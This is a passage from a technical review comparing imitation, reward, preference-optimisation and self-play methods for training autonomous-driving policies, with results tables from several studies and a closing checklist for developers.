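| BC-SAC (cloning and reward) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than plain behavioural cloning. The comparison with MGAIL is more useful because both policies were trained in closed loop, while the plain cloning policy was not. Across all scenes, BC-SAC was no safer than MGAIL and made less progress, so some of its safety may have come from driving more cautiously. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe.

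Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each method by hand. BC-SAC scraped the side of something 8 times and left the road twice, while MGAIL did so 16 and 8 times. But in 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed car drove into the agent after it had left the recorded path. Real drivers might have braked, so the test may understate BC-SAC's advantage. BC-SAC also had 7 collisions from straying into another lane or merging badly, which the reward didn't cover, while MGAIL had none.

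### Preferences added to imitation

People's preferences can cover qualities that a written reward rule omits. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained Waymo model on 2,037 scenes from the company's rated dataset. The model receives positions, road lines and traffic lights and proposes 12 five-second paths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's vision-language model, picked the best path using camera images and drawings of all 12. Each choice gave 11 pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the chosen path preferred to each of the others, so training used no written reward rule or separate reward model.

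| Fine-tuning | Rater score, central path | Rater score, average of 12 paths | Distance from the top-rated human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 7.08 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's preferences only | 7.44 | 7.37 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 7.86 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human preferences | 8.01 | 7.98 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and Gemini's preferences | 8.16 | 8.07 | 2.88 m |

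The first column gives Waymo's rater feedback score for only the path in the middle of the 12. The last column measures distance from the same kind of path that the imitation versions learned to copy, so it favours them.

The imitation version learned from human ratings and the preference version from Gemini's choices, so the two differed in the source of their labels as well as their loss. Gemini also had to choose among the model's own 12 paths, whereas imitation could train the model on a better path that it hadn't generated. The results of 7.84 and 7.44 therefore don't show that imitation is a better training method than preference optimisation.

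The third and fourth rows are a fairer comparison, because both use human ratings. Training the model on the raters' ranking of three paths, as well as to imitate the best one, raised the score by 0.17. Gemini's pairs raised it by 0.32, although Gemini's own choices had scored only 0.07 more than the paths the model considered most likely. The researchers suggest that 11 comparisons per scene taught the model more about what to avoid than the three from human ratings.

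The study gives no margins of error for these scores, which come from a test set of 479 scenes. All the tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether any version would drive more safely.

### Rewards that resemble the test

In Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, the network, sensors and training scenes stayed the same while the signal changed. The policy chooses among 8,192 fixed paths, which the researchers derived from human driving. In the combined version, the training target for each path's probability is proportional to

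NAVSIM score · exp(−0.1 · distance from the human path).

The score comes from the benchmark's written rules. A path with half the score of another needs to be about 7 units closer to the human path to get the same probability, so the score matters more than the distance unless the scores are similar.

A second stage trains the policy with DPO on pairs of paths chosen from 1,024 samples. The preferred path is the one with the highest combined target. The rejected path is the one closest to the human's among those with a NAVSIM score below 0.3, so the policy learns to avoid paths that look human but are unsafe.

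| Training signal | NAVSIM score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 |
| Rules only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 |
| Both, then DPO | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 |

Training on the rules alone gave a higher total score than imitation but a worse collision score, which Shang and colleagues attribute to aggressive driving. Combining rules and imitation kept most of the progress and removed the extra collisions. Always rejecting the path with the lowest target gave 89.3, compared with 90.0 when the rejected paths were chosen more carefully. However, the DPO version trained for ten more epochs, which could account for part of its gain.

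The researchers used the same rules to train and score these policies, so a higher score is partly to be expected. Bench2Drive uses a different score, but the researchers did not report results there for an imitation-only version of their policy. The full policy's driving score of 62.0 was only about two points above that of TCP, an older system trained by imitation.

*Alpamayo-R1* used a broader reward. After learning to predict paths and then to explain driving decisions from 700,000 labelled video segments, the model went through reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward:

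- A large reasoning model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation.
- A program checked whether the planned path did what the explanation described, and gave 1 or 0.
- A formula penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the expert's path.

The reward therefore combined a model's judgement, written rules and some further imitation. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the effect of adding these rewards to the training of a version with half a billion parameters.

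| Training | Distance from the human path | Explanation grade | Match between explanation and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Explanation reward added | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Consistency reward also added | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Safety reward also added | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanations made them better but less connected to what the car planned to do. Close encounters fell by nearly half overall, mostly from adding the safety reward. The explanation grade and the match between explanation and path also each improved most when its own reward was added. Distance from the human path, however, fell most with the consistency reward, which doesn't measure that distance.

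These figures come from the model's most likely plans for recorded scenes. The closed-loop simulation measured the benefit of explanations, not of reinforcement learning. In it, a version that wrote explanations left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for one that only planned paths. The reinforcement learning stage also used a mix of random scenes and scenes chosen because the model's preferences disagreed with the reward. Giving another version more imitation training on the same scenes would have shown how much of the improvement came from the reward.

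### Thirty minutes of human driving

In those studies, demonstrations supplied most of the initial skill. A policy can instead learn mainly by trial and error, with a small amount of human driving data used to steer it towards human habits. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tried this with 30 minutes of recordings. In unfamiliar scenes with replayed human traffic, a policy trained by self-play alone reached its destination in 67% of attempts and collided in 27%. Adding a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from the recordings changed these rates to 76% and 15%. The cloned policy collided about as often as the one trained with the penalty, but reached its destination in only 44% of attempts.

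Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with far more practice. Their rule-based reward gives +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training minimises

reinforcement learning loss + λ · KL(cloned policy ‖ new policy)

in the situations that the new policy reaches. The new policy starts with random weights, so the cloned one guides its behaviour without being its starting point. Each policy practised for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, and training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

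The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. They also tested SMART, an imitation model that had received some extra closed-loop training.

| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with cloned policy | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
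| Self-play with cloned policy | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, since the reward, simulator and amount of practice were the same. Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but made the car leave the road more often, so the share of fully successful drives hardly changed.

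The regularised policy's remaining collisions were less severe, though. With plain self-play, 23% of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% for the regularised policy. Regularised policies also took longer to finish their drives, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8, and the researchers' videos show them leaving larger gaps and yielding more at junctions.

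The comparison with SMART is harder to interpret because both the networks and the amount of experience differed. SMART learned from at most 225 million recorded steps, about a ninetieth of what the self-play policies experienced. It still drove more like the recorded humans, scoring 0.755 for realism, compared with 0.725 for self-play with 30 minutes of human driving and 0.680 for self-play alone. More human data did not raise the self-play policy's realism score.

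The "thirty minutes" figure also leaves out some of the human input, because the starting positions, destinations and road maps in the practice scenes came from recorded drives. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the regularised policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Because these policies receive exact positions instead of camera images, a developer would still need a method like *TerraTransfer*'s distillation to put one in a car.

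### A higher score without a reward

*LEAD*'s student, trained only by imitation, has a driving score of 95 on Bench2Drive. TakeVLA, which learned partly from human takeovers and reinforcement learning, has 89.7 and is the best policy with further training in the July 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues. Success rates differ more, at 87% for the *LEAD* student and 74% for TakeVLA.

These figures show that a policy can reach a very high score on short CARLA routes without a reward, but too much else differs between the policies to conclude that imitation works better than reward training. *LEAD*'s student had lidar and radar as well as cameras, and its expert had been redesigned to suit the student. The survey's table lists each policy's language model, but not its sensors, expert or training data.

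Such differences can easily account for a gap of five or six points, since changes to the expert and the route input alone added nearly six points to the *LEAD* student's score. According to *LEAD*, only about two points had separated the best published method from the fifth best.

A policy's score after reward training is also hard to interpret without its score before. Drive My Way, the method for matching individual drivers, started from SimLingo, which scores 85.1 on Bench2Drive. The survey lists Drive My Way at 82.7, which is 2.4 points lower but could easily be mistaken for a gain if seen alone. Its reward training aimed at personal style, so a small loss in driving score doesn't mean the training failed.

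A fair experiment could train two copies of the *LEAD* student further, one with a reward and the other by imitation, using the same scenes and computing time. The long routes of Longest6 v2 would be a better test than Bench2Drive, where the student already nearly matches its expert's driving score.

### The approaches side by side

The table below brings together the studies in this and earlier sections. "Audit" means finding out before release what behaviour the training encourages.

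| Approach | Data needed | What the developer must specify | Off the demonstrated path | Typical failure | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Many recordings of a good expert | Expert, inputs, output and loss | No guidance unless the data include recoveries | Drift, shortcuts and copied bad habits | Recordings are easy to inspect, but what the network learned from them is not |
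| Conditional imitation | Recordings with reliable commands or goals | Also the form of the commands | Target points can pull the car back, sometimes dangerously | Ignoring a command, or obeying an unsafe one | Fairly easy: change the command and compare the plans |
| Teacher-student distillation | A simulator or labelled scenes, plus sensor data | The teacher and what it may see | The teacher can label the student's own driving | Copying decisions that depend on hidden information | The teacher is easy to question in simulation; the student is harder |
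| Reward written as rules | Many attempts in a simulator, or scored plans | Every aim and its weight | Guidance wherever the program can score the result | Exploiting whatever the rules omit | Rules are readable, but their combined effect needs testing |
| Learned reward model | Demonstrations or comparisons, then scored attempts | Whose driving or judgement counts | A score is always available, but may be wrong in unfamiliar situations | Exploiting the model's errors | Hard, though clear cases can expose bad rankings |
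| Preference optimisation | Pairs of plans with a verdict | Who judges, and which plans to compare | Little guidance where there are no pairs | Fitting noisy verdicts, or favouring a plan nobody judged | Single pairs are easy to check, but the overall trade-offs are not |
| Imitation with a reward | Demonstrations and scored attempts | The reward and the weight of imitation | The reward can guide the policy where demonstrations run out | Bad habits that the reward doesn't penalise | Versions trained on each signal alone help to locate a fault |

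### Choosing what to train next

A developer with a fast simulator and very few expert recordings could reasonably start with self-play and a small amount of human driving data.

1. **Clone a policy and sort its failures.** Let it drive on long routes in unfamiliar places, then group the failures by cause. An average score won't show whether the car is drifting, ignoring its route or copying a bad habit.
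2. **Check the expert.** If the expert makes the same mistake, as with rolling stops, replace or relabel those recordings. More of the same data would only teach the mistake more thoroughly.
3. **Check what the policy can observe.** If the expert reacted to a hidden pedestrian or followed a more detailed route, limit what the expert uses or give the policy better inputs. No reward can make a hidden pedestrian visible, although it can teach the car to slow down where one might appear.
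4. **Teach recovery.** If the policy drives well from the expert's positions but badly from its own, let it practise in the simulator with an expert labelling the situations it reaches.
5. **See whether the right manoeuvre is available.** Sample many plans in the scenes where the policy fails. Yang and colleagues note that if picking the best of a growing number of samples soon stops helping, the policy's range of plans is probably the limit. Add demonstrations of the missing manoeuvre before training on a reward.
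6. **Write a rule for faults that a program can measure.** Collisions and leaving the road are good candidates. Keep a cloning loss or a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, and make sure that the reward ranks a safe drive above a parked car and a parked car above a crash.
7. **Collect comparisons for faults that people can recognise but not define.** An awkwardly timed merge is an example. Let raters declare ties. Use DPO for a fixed set of pairs, or a reward model if the policy will keep producing new plans that need scores.
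8. **Train a control.** Give a second copy of the policy the same scenes and computing time, but only imitation. Use at least three seeds for each, and compare them on closed-loop measures that the reward did not include. If the reward-trained policy doesn't do better there, keep the imitation-only version and return to the failures from step 1.
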